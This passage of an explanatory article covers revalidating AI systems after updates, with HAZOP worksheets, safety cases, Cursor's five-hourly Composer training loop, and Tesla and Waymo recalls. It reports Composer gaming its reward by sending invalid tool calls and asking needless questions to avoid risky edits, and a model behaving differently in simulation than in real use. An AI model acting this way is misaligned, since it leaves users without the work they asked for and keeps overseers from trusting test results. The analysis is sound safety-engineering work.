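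SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", and a developer that expected an update to be subtle would have had little reason to think the phrase applied. The law might not cover GPT-4o. According to the website TensorFeed, the law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI has not published how many it used to train GPT-4o. Where the law applies, the developer has to publish its report, so customers can read it.

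The April update would have triggered OpenAI's stage reviews if every new version has to pass through them, whatever its expected effect. But the update passed its release review. Stage reviews are useful only if the company acts on what its staff notice during them. OpenAI did so in July 2026, when limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the pre-deployment evaluations had missed. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations.

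OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes a still earlier trigger, arguing that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The April update involved reinforcement learning, but routine training of an existing chat model might not count as a frontier run.

The EU, Anthropic and California rules all depend on the developer estimating how much an update has changed a model before deciding whether to do the analysis that would measure the change. A developer that misjudges an update may therefore skip the analysis when it is needed. OpenAI misjudged its April 2025 update and concluded afterwards that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch".

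### Revalidating after every change of version

A customer can avoid that judgement by treating every new version as a trigger for re-evaluation. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for an imaginary company, RobotCorp. The company makes robots that work alongside people, and it wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software.

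RobotCorp cannot rely on Google DeepMind's published safety case alone. The case depends on oversight inside Google that a customer does not receive with the model. It also concerns severe harm, which Barrett and colleagues take to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit is $10 million. The developer triggers above are similarly limited for the refinery, where an ignored alarm could injure several people but cause far less harm than SB 53 addresses.

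Barrett and colleagues identify the agent's configuration by its model version, its permissions and its scaffold, the software that connects the model to tools and instructions. If any of these changes, such as the model moving from Gemini 2.5 to 2.6, the agent may not merge code into RobotCorp's products until the company has revalidated it. The equivalent at the refinery would be to switch off the alarm explainer after every version change until it had passed its tests. The rule depends on the supplier changing the version label whenever it changes the model, so a silent update might not trigger revalidation.

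One member of the team, playing the decision-maker, recorded another gap in the rule. The agent might become more effective as it accumulates context and becomes familiar with the code and its reviewers, without any change to its configuration. RobotCorp's case covers three months, which limits how long such a change could go unexamined.

Revalidation would be easier if the model's developer provided more of the evidence. Barrett and colleagues want developers to supply a safety case for the model as a component, listing the model's known failure modes, the conditions under which the case holds and the exact configuration it covers. Makers of industrial safety components already provide comparable manuals, but frontier AI developers do not.

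### Predicting the effect of an update

Barrett and colleagues also propose tests of whether the person who approves a system understands it. In one, an expert prepares six changes and keeps them secret until the test. The suggested changes include an unvalidated model update, halving the human reviewers' capacity, and adding a second copy of the agent. For each change, the decision-maker writes down how the hazards would shift and which claims in the safety case would weaken. The decision-maker passes if at least five predictions are correct or well reasoned. Any confident mistake goes into a register of things the decision-maker does not understand.

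In another test, which borrows from HAZOP, the decision-maker has 90 minutes to examine the system without automated help, using the guide words NO, PARTIAL, WRONG LEVEL, DEFERRED, ASSUMED and AS-IF. They look for unrecorded defeaters, or reasons a claim in the safety case might fail, and an expert must judge at least two of these new and credible. Barrett and colleagues suggest a similar sweep of the safety case itself, with each claim, assumption or piece of evidence as a node.

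The table applies the six words to the refinery's claim that its model corrects wrong diagnoses. The interpretations are only examples.

| Guide word | Possible defeater |
|---|---|
| NO | Nobody has tested the version now in use |
| PARTIAL | The tests contain single questions but no long conversations |
| WRONG LEVEL | The supplier tested the model alone, without the refinery's prompt and manuals |
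| DEFERRED | Staff have postponed the retest until the next shutdown |
| ASSUMED | The team takes it for granted that the supplier announces every update |
| AS-IF | The team treats operators' satisfaction as if it measured accuracy |

DEFERRED and ASSUMED are more likely than any of the HILLS guide words to make a team ask whether its evidence is out of date. The AS-IF entry describes something close to the mistake OpenAI made with its A/B test.

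Nobody has yet taken these tests, so there is no evidence that people who pass them make better decisions. When the prediction test uses an imaginary change, the expert can judge only whether the answer seems right. The refinery could instead use a real change when a pinned version is retired. Before running its regression tests on the replacement, the team could write down which worksheet rows it expects to get worse and how confident it is, then compare those predictions with the results. After several updates, the refinery would have some evidence of how well its engineers can tell which rows to reopen.

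## A coding model updated every five hours

RobotCorp's rule of revalidating after every version change works only if a version stays in use long enough for someone to test it. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor described a model, Composer, that could change several times a day. Composer is an agent that edits a user's code and runs commands, and Cursor was training it on users' responses to the current version. This is continual learning in batches, where the weights stay fixed for a few hours before a new set replaces them.

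### From users' reactions to a new version

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. People use the current version, and Cursor's software records how they respond to it.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from these sessions and turns the responses into reward signals.
3. The training system adjusts all the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
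4. Cursor runs the new version through its tests to look for significant regressions. They include CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' work.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes live and the cycle starts again.

Cursor released these versions behind Auto, a setting that chooses a model for each request. The company explained in the forum thread *Which models are behind Cursor Auto mode?* that the set of models changes and that it keeps no public list. Each new version is therefore a silent update for someone using Auto, who might know that Cursor updates Composer often but not which version wrote a particular edit.

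Developers usually train coding models in simulated projects, and Cursor does this too. It added live training because a simulated computer is much easier to build than a simulated person. Jackson and colleagues report these effects on Composer 1.5 from A/B tests:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
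| Delay | −10.3% |

The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error. The first measure could also mislead if Cursor counts kept edits as a share of all edits. Suppose the agent receives 80 easy requests and 20 hard ones, and users keep 95 percent of the easy edits and half of the hard ones, or 86 of 100 in total. If the agent stops attempting the hard requests, users keep 76 of 80, so the measure rises from 86 to 95 percent even though users get ten fewer useful edits.

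### Why the versions follow so quickly

Cursor first used live training on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

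$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion when its chance of acceptance is above 25 percent, and showing nothing otherwise.

To raise the average reward $J$, the training system changes the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model makes suggestion $a$ in situation $s$, and $R$ is the reward. The average has to be over suggestions from the current model. Once the weights change, the old data come from a different model, so Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect data for the next step. A safety team could require a week's review between versions, but then the model would get only one training step a week.

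For Tab, releasing a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so each version would have answered roughly 25 to 33 million before the next one arrived. A fault affecting one request in a million would have appeared dozens of times in that period.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. Nearly all the benefit came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

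It is unclear whether Cursor still trains its models this way. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Cursor had removed its documentation for Composer 1.5, the version in the A/B tests. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* and *Introducing Grok 4.5* present later models as ordinary named releases and do not mention a five-hour cycle, although Cursor trained Grok 4.5 partly on records of users' interactions. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company in August (The Information, *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*), and Cursor became Grok Build in November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). None of this shows that the practice stopped. The March account is best read as evidence that a company can run such a loop on a widely used product.

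### Two faults that the loop taught the model

Composer often calls tools to do things such as read a file or run a command. Cursor's training system originally discarded any example in which the tool call was invalid. Composer could therefore avoid a negative reward by making an invalid call on a task it was likely to fail, and it began to do so. The reward arrangement is enough to explain this behavior, though Jackson and colleagues call it deliberate. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples. In its account, Cursor does not explain how anyone noticed the problem.

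The second fault was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it did not write. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not penalise unnecessary ones, and the share of responses containing edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor's staff caught this through monitoring and changed the reward function, after which the editing rate stabilised.

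An invented example shows why correcting the first fault would not have prevented the second. Suppose a good edit earns 1 point, a bad edit loses 1 point, and the model has a 30 percent chance of getting a hard task right.

| What the model does | Average reward at first | After broken calls count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the edit | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Sends a broken tool call | 0 | −1 |
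| Asks a needless question | 0 | 0 |

After the first correction, an attempt scores better than a broken call, but a question still scores better than both. Penalizing every question would create the opposite fault by making the model guess at ambiguous requests. Cursor has not published its actual reward values or the details of the second correction.

Negative rewards for broken tool calls may also have little effect in long tasks. According to Cursor's announcement of Composer 2.5, one failed call among hundreds barely changes the final reward. For that model, Cursor inserted a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of the mistake and measured how the hint changed the model's next-word probabilities. It then trained the model to produce similar probabilities at that point without the hint.

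Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward, but they argue that it also makes exploits easier to detect. In a simulation, a cheating model gets a higher score, while real users notice that their work is not getting done. This argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, which it did not in either fault. Users can also reward the wrong thing, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery. Developers can detect exploits in simulated training too. Cursor's monitoring tools detected Composer 2.5 recovering deleted code from leftover files during simulated tasks.

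### What the release check could miss

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of more than whether code runs. Besides CursorBench, Cursor has separate tests for ambiguous requests, following instructions, code quality, interruptions by the user, and whether the model leaves code alone when the user has only asked a question. The report covers simulated training, so Cursor may not have run all of these tests in the five-hour cycle.

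These tests would not have reliably caught a model that asked needless questions. A model that never edits would do well on the test for leaving code alone but fail CursorBench, whose tasks require a median of 181 changed lines. A model that had only started to avoid risky edits might lose too few points on CursorBench for the drop to count as a significant regression.

Two later disclosures give further reason to doubt the check. The technical report presents CursorBench as free of training data because its tasks come from Cursor's own sessions. In July 2026, Cursor acknowledged that an earlier copy of its codebase had accidentally entered Grok 4.5's training data, giving that model an advantage on the benchmark. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from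 a real one and behaves differently in each. A version could therefore pass in simulation and still misbehave with users, though Cursor runs its tests on a copy of the production software, which should make the difference harder for the model to detect.

### More versions than anyone can review

Cursor can reasonably let users find some of the faults because a programmer can usually read an edit before relying on it and undo it afterwards. In a safety-critical plant such as the refinery, an operator might discover a fault by watching the pressure rise. The comparison still shows what would happen to a hazard study if someone trained a plant's model at this pace.

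One version every five hours is 4.8 a day, or about 8,800 in the five years that a chemical plant may leave between revalidations. This is the maximum rate, and rejected versions would lower it. If six people held a four-hour HAZOP meeting for each version at the maximum rate, the meetings would take about 115 hours of staff time a day, and each would end about an hour before the next version was due.

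Most of those meetings would probably find nothing, because successive versions differ little. But small differences can add up, as they do in a plant with creeping change. Suppose each version edits code 0.5 percent less often than the one before, and the release check allows a fall of 1 percent. Every version passes, but after five days and 24 versions the editing rate is down by about 11 percent.

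### A HAZOP of the update loop

A HAZOP study could instead treat the update loop as the node, since the loop stays much the same while the versions change. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict the effects of actions, similarly treats "feedback and update" as a separate stage because errors can persist through updates. The survey does not apply guide words to that stage, and Cursor has not published a HAZOP of its loop. The worksheet below is an original illustration that no team has tested.

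The design intent is to make the model more useful, keep harmful versions out of service and withdraw any that get through. The node's properties include the reward signal, the release check and the rollback, meaning the return to an earlier version. Four of the standard guide words suggest these deviations:

| Guide word | Reward signal | Release check | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO | Some actions receive no reward | A version goes live without a check | Nobody has kept a usable earlier version |
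| MORE | One signal outweighs the rest | The check is so strict that it blocks repairs | Staff go back too far and undo a repair |
| LATE | The user responds after the model has changed | Results arrive after release | Several later versions inherit the fault |
| OTHER THAN | The reward measures a lack of complaints instead of useful work | Leaked test tasks make the score measure memory | Old weights run with new tools or instructions |

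The LATE reward is already a foreseeable problem. In March, users typically responded to an edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work unattended for several hours or longer, so a user's verdict on an overnight task might arrive after two new versions have been deployed. The verdict would be clearer because it would cover the finished job, but it would apply to a model no longer in use.

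Three of the twelve deviations might be recorded in the worksheet as follows. The first is based on a fault that Cursor reported, and the other two are plausible extensions.

| Deviation | Causes | Consequences | Safeguards | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal, NO: some actions receive no reward | The software discards broken tool calls | Broken calls become common on hard tasks | Broken calls count as negative examples | Track discarded examples by type; pause training if their share rises |
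| Release check, OTHER THAN: the check measures change since the last version instead of total change | Engineers set limits for a single update | Small losses accumulate unnoticed | Monitoring of the editing rate in live use | Also compare each version with a fixed one that a team has studied fully |
| Rollback, LATE: staff act days after a fault begins | The fault grows slowly; no alarm has a set threshold | The previous version has the fault too | None in Cursor's published account | Keep the fully studied version ready to run; set a threshold for restoring it; practise doing so |

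The rollback row needs particular care. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o, and in that time a five-hour loop could produce almost five more versions. Restoring the old weights is also not enough if training continues with the same reward, because the model would learn the same fault again. Staff would also have to stop the training and correct the reward before restarting.

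Re-analysis would be manageable because the team would reopen this worksheet when someone changed the reward function, the tests, the data collection or the release rule, but not for every new set of weights. Either of Cursor's corrections would have triggered a re-analysis. An ordinary management-of-change procedure can cover such changes, and a measured trigger, such as an editing rate outside an agreed range, can cover updates that change only the weights.

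With good records, the team could also make claims about the loop as a whole. If 2 percent of the 8,800 candidate versions are harmful and the release check catches 95 percent of those, about nine harmful versions would go live in five years. If the check caught 99 percent, about two would. These estimates assume that the check's chance of catching each harmful version is independent of the others. A fault that the tests don't cover could pass every time, and later versions could inherit it.

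An operator also could not use the estimate to determine whether tonight's version is one of the nine. If the refinery trained its valve model in such a loop, the study could show that every version must pass the furnace start-up tests, but it could not show that the current version will keep the valve open in conditions the tests omit. The refinery would therefore still need its enforced minimum opening. It could restrict the loop further with limits on change agreed in advance, as some medical-device makers do.

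## Tracing which safety evidence a vehicle update invalidates

Vehicle makers also change software already in use, and a faulty version can reach thousands of cars overnight. They cannot redo the whole safety analysis for every release, so researchers have looked for ways to trace a change to the evidence it undermines. Two recalls show how indirect a change's effects can be.

### Two updates that led to recalls

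Late on 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a new software version to owners testing its Full Self-Driving beta. The next morning, owners began to report false collision warnings and false automatic emergency braking. Tesla traced the fault to a lost connection between two on-board chips in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The connection failed when a car woke from a standby mode in which one chip was asleep. The neural networks that process video on that chip then ran less consistently and could calculate negative velocities for nearby vehicles. These errors set off the warnings and the braking, and a car that brakes without reason may be hit from behind.

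Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it switched off the two features or restored an earlier version. Engineers reproduced the fault by Sunday evening, tested a correction overnight and began sending it out on Monday. The recall eventually covered 11,728 cars. Tesla had received 39 customer reports that might relate to the fault and knew of no crashes or injuries. By 29 October, Tesla had corrected all but 17 of the cars identified by then.

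The team would have raised this fault if they had applied the guide word NO to the data passing between the chips at the moment of waking as well as in normal driving. Applying REVERSE to the velocity of other vehicles would have raised the effect even if nobody on the team knew about the standby mode. Tesla's account does not mention retraining the networks, so a rule to reopen the study only after retraining would probably have missed this update. The emergency response also affected other rows, because any row that listed automatic braking as a safeguard against an inattentive driver was wrong while that braking was off.

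In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 of its driverless vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some vehicles had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The software had features to keep the vehicles from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. These features caused the behaviour only after a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software could calculate that the car was in the bus's way and move it on.

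The first known event was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and Waymo installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents of Waymo cars passing stopped buses. Five happened after Waymo reassured the district about its software updates in a letter of 5 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of the cars in those five incidents may not yet have received the correction.

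The change to the prediction node added a cause to a HAZOP row for the node that decides when to move. Engineers could have traced this link because the predictions feed the decision, whereas fine-tuning a language model can change behaviour far from its target with no visible path between the two. A team might have found the problem by applying the guide word OTHER THAN to the predicted intention of a stationary bus, then checking every feature that uses the prediction.

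### Searching a safety case for what a change affects

One way to find such dependencies is to record them in the safety case so that software can search for them. Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, developed a method for this at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems and Siemens. Their example is a driverless factory vehicle that uses a camera and a learned detector for emergency braking. A model that is safe on one shop floor may be unsafe on another with narrower corridors or faster vehicles.

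They start from a safety case drawn as a tree. Its main claim splits into smaller claims, and the branches end in evidence or assumptions. The method then works as follows:

1. Engineers express each piece of evidence and each assumption as a measurable quantity or a logical formula.
2. They attach tags to its parts, such as "braking distance", and store everything in a database.
3. Someone learns of a possible change, perhaps from an incident report, a new factory layout or a warning from the vehicle's own monitoring.
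4. A query for the relevant tags lists the evidence to check.
5. Software or a person tests each item under the new conditions, and the tool shows any that fail in red.

The example formula supports a claim that false alarms from the detector are a nuisance but not a danger. If the vehicle stops for an object that does not exist, nothing should hit it from behind. With shorter symbols, the formula is

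$$\forall t:\ \big(d(t) \ge d_B \ \wedge\ FP(t) \ \wedge\ S(t)\big) \rightarrow \big(\forall t' \in [t,\ t+t_B]:\ d(t') > 0\big)$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| $d(t)$ | Distance to the vehicle behind at time $t$ | distance, AGV, rear-agent |
| $d_B$ | Longest braking distance of the vehicle behind | rear-agent, braking distance |
| $FP(t)$ | The detector reports an object that is not there | false positive, detection |
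| $S(t)$ | The combined sensors indicate something close ahead | fusion, detection |
| $t_B$ | Longest time the factory vehicle needs to stop | AGV, braking time |

"AGV" stands for automated guided vehicle, the factory vehicle. In words, if the vehicle behind is at least its own braking distance away when a false alarm occurs, the gap between them stays above zero until the AGV has stopped.

Suppose the factory buys a heavier tugger that often follows the vehicle. A query for "rear-agent" returns this formula. If the tugger needs 4 metres to stop but the site's rules keep it only 3 metres back, the formula's first condition is false and the safety argument no longer holds. A tool could still mark the formula as true, because in logic an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Engineers therefore have to check separately that the vehicle behind keeps a safe distance. The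 formula also covers only the time until the factory vehicle stops, when a heavy tugger might still be rolling. Cheng and colleagues describe the formula as substantially simplified, and a version for real use would need to fix both problems.

Their example of a change is a higher frame rate, where the detector processes more images per second. The vehicle would then detect an obstacle sooner and travel less far before stopping, so they conclude that the change does not compromise safety. This is right for stopping distance, but more images also give the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If it raises one every 100,000 images, the vehicle stops needlessly about every 2.8 hours at 10 images per second and every 1.4 hours at 20. Each extra stop is safe only if the vehicle behind keeps its distance. The higher frame rate is therefore relevant to the formula above, but a search for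 "frame rate" would not return the formula because it lacks that tag.

After the query, Cheng and colleagues distinguish three situations. If all the evidence still holds, engineers update the stored values, perhaps repeating some tests in case the argument has gaps. If some evidence fails, they try to restore it, for example by collecting more data. If the old argument no longer fits at all, people have to rework it. This would happen if a model that labels every pixel replaced one that draws boxes around objects, because the two make different kinds of mistake.

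Cheng and colleagues built a prototype but do not report how often a query misses affected evidence. The method works only if someone has thought of the right tags. An engineer at Tesla who searched for "standby mode" would have found the evidence for emergency braking only if a colleague had already recorded the dependency between the two.

*R-BED* (2026) proposes a register that relies less on descriptive tags. Each record names the exact configuration that produced the evidence, including the model, data, tools and monitoring settings. When one of these changes, the size of the change and the declared dependency determine whether the evidence is unaffected, needs a person's review or needs a new test. Each record also has a review date, so someone will eventually look at it even if no change matches the record, but an undeclared dependency goes unnoticed until then.

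### Whether retraining affects only a few claims

Another approach is to build the safety case so that retraining can affect only a small part of it. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), from the University of Waterloo and the car-parts maker DENSO, proposes such a structure for the perception software of automated cars. It starts with a limit on the probability that perception mistakes cause a crash, and divides this limit among dangerous situations, such as approaching a stopped car. For each situation, it multiplies three numbers: how often the situation arises, how often the detector makes a dangerous series of mistakes in it, and how often such a series ends in a crash.

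Only the second number normally depends on the detector. Salay and colleagues divide it further by conditions that make seeing harder, and suggest CV-HAZOP, the checklist for computer vision, as a source of those conditions. The lowest level of this breakdown is error rates for single frames. When developers retrain the detector, the list of claims stays the same. They measure the single-frame error rates again on the same test sets, and software recalculates everything above them.

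Salay and colleagues' case study uses PointPillars, which detects objects in laser scans. A car drives towards a stopped car at up to 40 km/h and scans the road ten times per second. They used simulation and physics to work out that losing track of the stopped car for five frames could interrupt braking long enough to cause a crash. The car's tracking software keeps an object on record until the detector has missed it for nine frames in a row, so a crash requires at least 14 missed frames out of a maximum of 55.

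| Measure | Uncrowded scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Same rate with a 99% confidence margin | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Upper limit on the chance of 14 or more misses | 0.00115% | 0.206% |
| Upper limit on the share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two limits by the shares of scenes gives about one dangerous series in 10,000 approaches. If a car meets a stopped car every 500 metres, as Salay and colleagues assume, that is one every 5,000 kilometres. This is a deliberately cautious limit rather than a prediction. Crowded scenes account for almost nine-tenths of it, although the detector missed slightly fewer cars there, because 67 frames leave a wide margin of error.

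Salay and colleagues did not retrain the detector to see whether the effects stayed within the expected claims, but their figures are enough to test the idea with arithmetic, and it fails in an important case. The calculation assumes that misses are independent. Suppose a retrained detector never detects one car in 1,000, perhaps because of an unusual shape, but otherwise performs as before. Its miss rate in uncrowded scenes rises from 5.2 to 5.3 percent, and the recalculated chance of 14 misses rises only from about 1.2 to 1.4 in 100,000. The real chance is at least 1 in 1,000, because the detector misses the unusual car in every frame.

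Salay and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption fails for unusual cars and suggest separate formulas for them. After retraining, a team would therefore have to check this assumption as well as the error rates. It could run the new version on recorded drives and count how often misses come in long runs.

Retraining could also break the assumption that once the software detects a car, it gets everything else about that car right. A retrained detector might find the stopped car but place it in the next lane, and the count of missed cars would not include this error. Tesla's system made a comparable error when it assigned negative velocities to vehicles it had detected.

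Updates often change more than the detector. If the same release made the tracking software drop a car after four misses instead of nine, a crash could follow nine missed frames instead of 14. The limit for uncrowded scenes would rise about 900-fold, to roughly 1 percent, even with the same detector. Salay and colleagues do not claim to cover this case, because their argument assumes that the other components work as designed.

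The structure is still useful because it separates the numbers that need new tests from those that can usually be kept. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives a safer general rule, which is to re-examine every evaluation link whose object, conditions or assumptions the update changes. That rule would require re-examining both the detector's error rates and the independence assumption.

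### Measurements that reopen a claim

Queries start from a known change, but safety performance indicators can reveal a problem when nobody knows what has changed. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, defines such an indicator as a measured value with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the value crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt. Lagging indicators count harm or failures, such as accidents, after they happen. Leading indicators give earlier warning, for example by counting objects that the detector identified with low confidence.

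Waymo's rate of passing stopped school buses worked as a lagging indicator, since engineers traced its rise to the faulty predictions. But Waymo first installed the correction 44 days after the first known event, whereas Tesla began sending its correction within two days of the faulty release. Tesla's fault was easier to notice because each false braking event sounded a chime and a driver was there to report it.

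*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers should respond when a threshold is breached. They first look for the root cause. They may find that an assumption behind the threshold was wrong and recalibrate it, or they may have to change the vehicle and the structure of the safety argument. In one example, an automated truck that must not drive in heavy snow too often fails to recognise snowfall. Its makers might adjust the threshold, restrict where the truck drives or fit different sensors. Adjusting the threshold is by far the cheapest option, so a company should have to show why the old value was wrong before changing it.

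A breach can also lower a numerical measure of confidence in the claim. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, tested this on a detector that looks for traffic cones around roadworks. They divide confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With $r$ favourable and $s$ unfavourable observations,

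$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

Before deployment, the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.66 percent. These counts give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Herd and colleagues then added some uncertainty because the test data might be poor.

During operation, a monitor examines ten frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Herd and colleagues combine the ten results with the earlier evidence, then move some belief into disbelief if there were any violations. They add this penalty because new violations would otherwise barely change the belief. For example, adding two violations in ten frames to the earlier count would lower belief only from 0.9558 to 0.9551. The disbelief from those ten frames alone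 is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the penalty moves that share of the belief into disbelief, belief falls to about 0.80.

Herd and colleagues ran the method in a driving simulator. In one scene the detector missed several cones, probably because they hid one another, and belief in the claim dropped quickly and recovered slowly. In a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. A short night-time drive left considerable uncertainty because it produced few observations. The measure behaved as intended, but the researchers did not test whether it would detect a bad software update.

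The threshold in this example is too loose for the claim. A detector that misses 40 percent of the cones in every frame never causes a violation, so confidence in its performance would keep rising even though it had become far worse than in the original test. Because of the penalty, belief also no longer estimates the success rate, so engineers would have to find by trial the level of belief at which to act. Missed cones can be counted in the simulator, where every cone's position is known, but not by a car on a real road. A manufacturer might instead count cones for which the camera and the laser scanner give different results, or cones that the detector finds unusually late.

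To avoid reacting to brief fluctuations, Herd and colleagues suggest acting only when a drop in confidence lasts for a set time or number of observations. The response could be more human supervision or targeted retraining. Retraining would produce a new version, and someone would have to check its evidence before release.

### A standing claim for every update

Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the University of Ottawa have combined change control, testing and indicators in a reusable outline. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, call it the continuous-evolution pattern. Its main claim is "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U", and four kinds of support stand beneath it:

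- The developer followed a formal change procedure, with a way to return to the previous version.
- The new version shows no statistically significant decline on safety tests compared with the previous one or with another system.
- Safety performance indicators stay within limits that the developer set beforehand.
- Records show who revalidated and approved the updated safety case.

Each piece of evidence needs a date and a link to earlier versions. This makes the safety case easier to maintain, because the same questions have to be answered for every update. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which reviews one developer's argument that its model cannot secretly pursue harmful aims, likewise recommends naming the events that require a new evaluation and the conditions under which the case no longer holds.

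The requirement about statistical significance is weak. Suppose the old version of a braking system fails 2 of 100 tests and the new one fails 5. The difference would not be significant in a standard statistical test, so the update would pass even though failures had more than doubled. Running fewer tests would make it even easier to pass. Lee and colleagues offer a better rule in another of their patterns, for systems without known right answers. The developer has to show, with a stated level of confidence, that any increase in risk is below a fixed margin. A developer who ran too few tests would be unable to show this.

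The indicators also have no data from real use on the day of release. A developer could run the new version in the background first, comparing its decisions with those of the version in control. Lee and colleagues' case study, a government system for assessing tenders, uses a different pattern, so it does not show how well the continuous-evolution pattern works.

### Linking a worksheet row to claims

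A HAZOP team could use these methods by giving each part of a worksheet row its own claim and tags. The table does this for the factory vehicle, using the deviation AS WELL AS, in which the detector reports a real scene plus an object that is not there. The figures and most of the entries are invented.

| Part of the row | Entry | Linked claim | Tags | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design intent | Brake for objects in the path and for nothing else | The specification covers every kind of object on this site | site, object type | A new site or new equipment |
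| Cause | False alarm from the detector | At most one false alarm in 100,000 images | detection, model version, camera | Retraining; a new camera |
| Consequence | The vehicle behind hits the factory vehicle at low speed | No vehicle behind travels faster than 2 metres per second | rear-agent, speed | A faster tugger |
| Safeguard | The vehicle behind keeps its distance | The gap is never shorter than the braking distance | rear-agent, braking distance | A heavier tugger; a measured gap that is too short |
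| Risk ranking | Low | At most four needless stops in ten hours | false positive, frame rate | Retraining; a higher frame rate; more than four stops |

After retraining, a search for "model version" would return the cause. The team would also reopen the ranking, because its number of stops depends on the false-alarm rate. They could leave the other three entries closed unless the tests revealed a new kind of mistake. If the factory instead bought a heavier tugger, the team would reopen the safeguard even though the model hadn't changed. The detector's failure to see a real object would need a separate row with its own claims, perhaps with a recalculated reliability target like the one for the underwater vehicle.

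The links would also help reviewers find omissions. A row with no claim under it is a known hazard that the safety case does not address. Bloomfield and colleagues' templates for autonomous systems list untreated hazards among the reasons to doubt a safety case. Reviewers could also look for claims with no row, which may address hazards that the HAZOP team forgot to record.

### Hazards that nobody has written down

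If an update creates a hazard that no row or claim covers, queries and indicators can both show no problem, because a query returns only existing records and an indicator measures only what someone chose to count.

Salay and colleagues include a claim for crashes outside their listed situations. To estimate how many of these there might be, they point to a US catalogue of situations that precede crashes, which covers 99.4 percent of reported crashes involving light vehicles. The remaining 0.6 percent could serve as a basis for the estimate. They note that this assumes data from human drivers also apply to automated ones. The school-bus recall is a reason to doubt that assumption, because people who drive past stopped school buses rarely do so to get out of the bus's way.

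Lee and colleagues think a complete list of hazards is impossible for AI systems, because developers discover some abilities and risks only in tests that resemble real use. They propose that the safety case include the continuing search for hazards as evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) takes a similar view of robots and other machines with AI, and lists software updates, incidents and newly discovered hazards as reasons to reanalyse a deployment.

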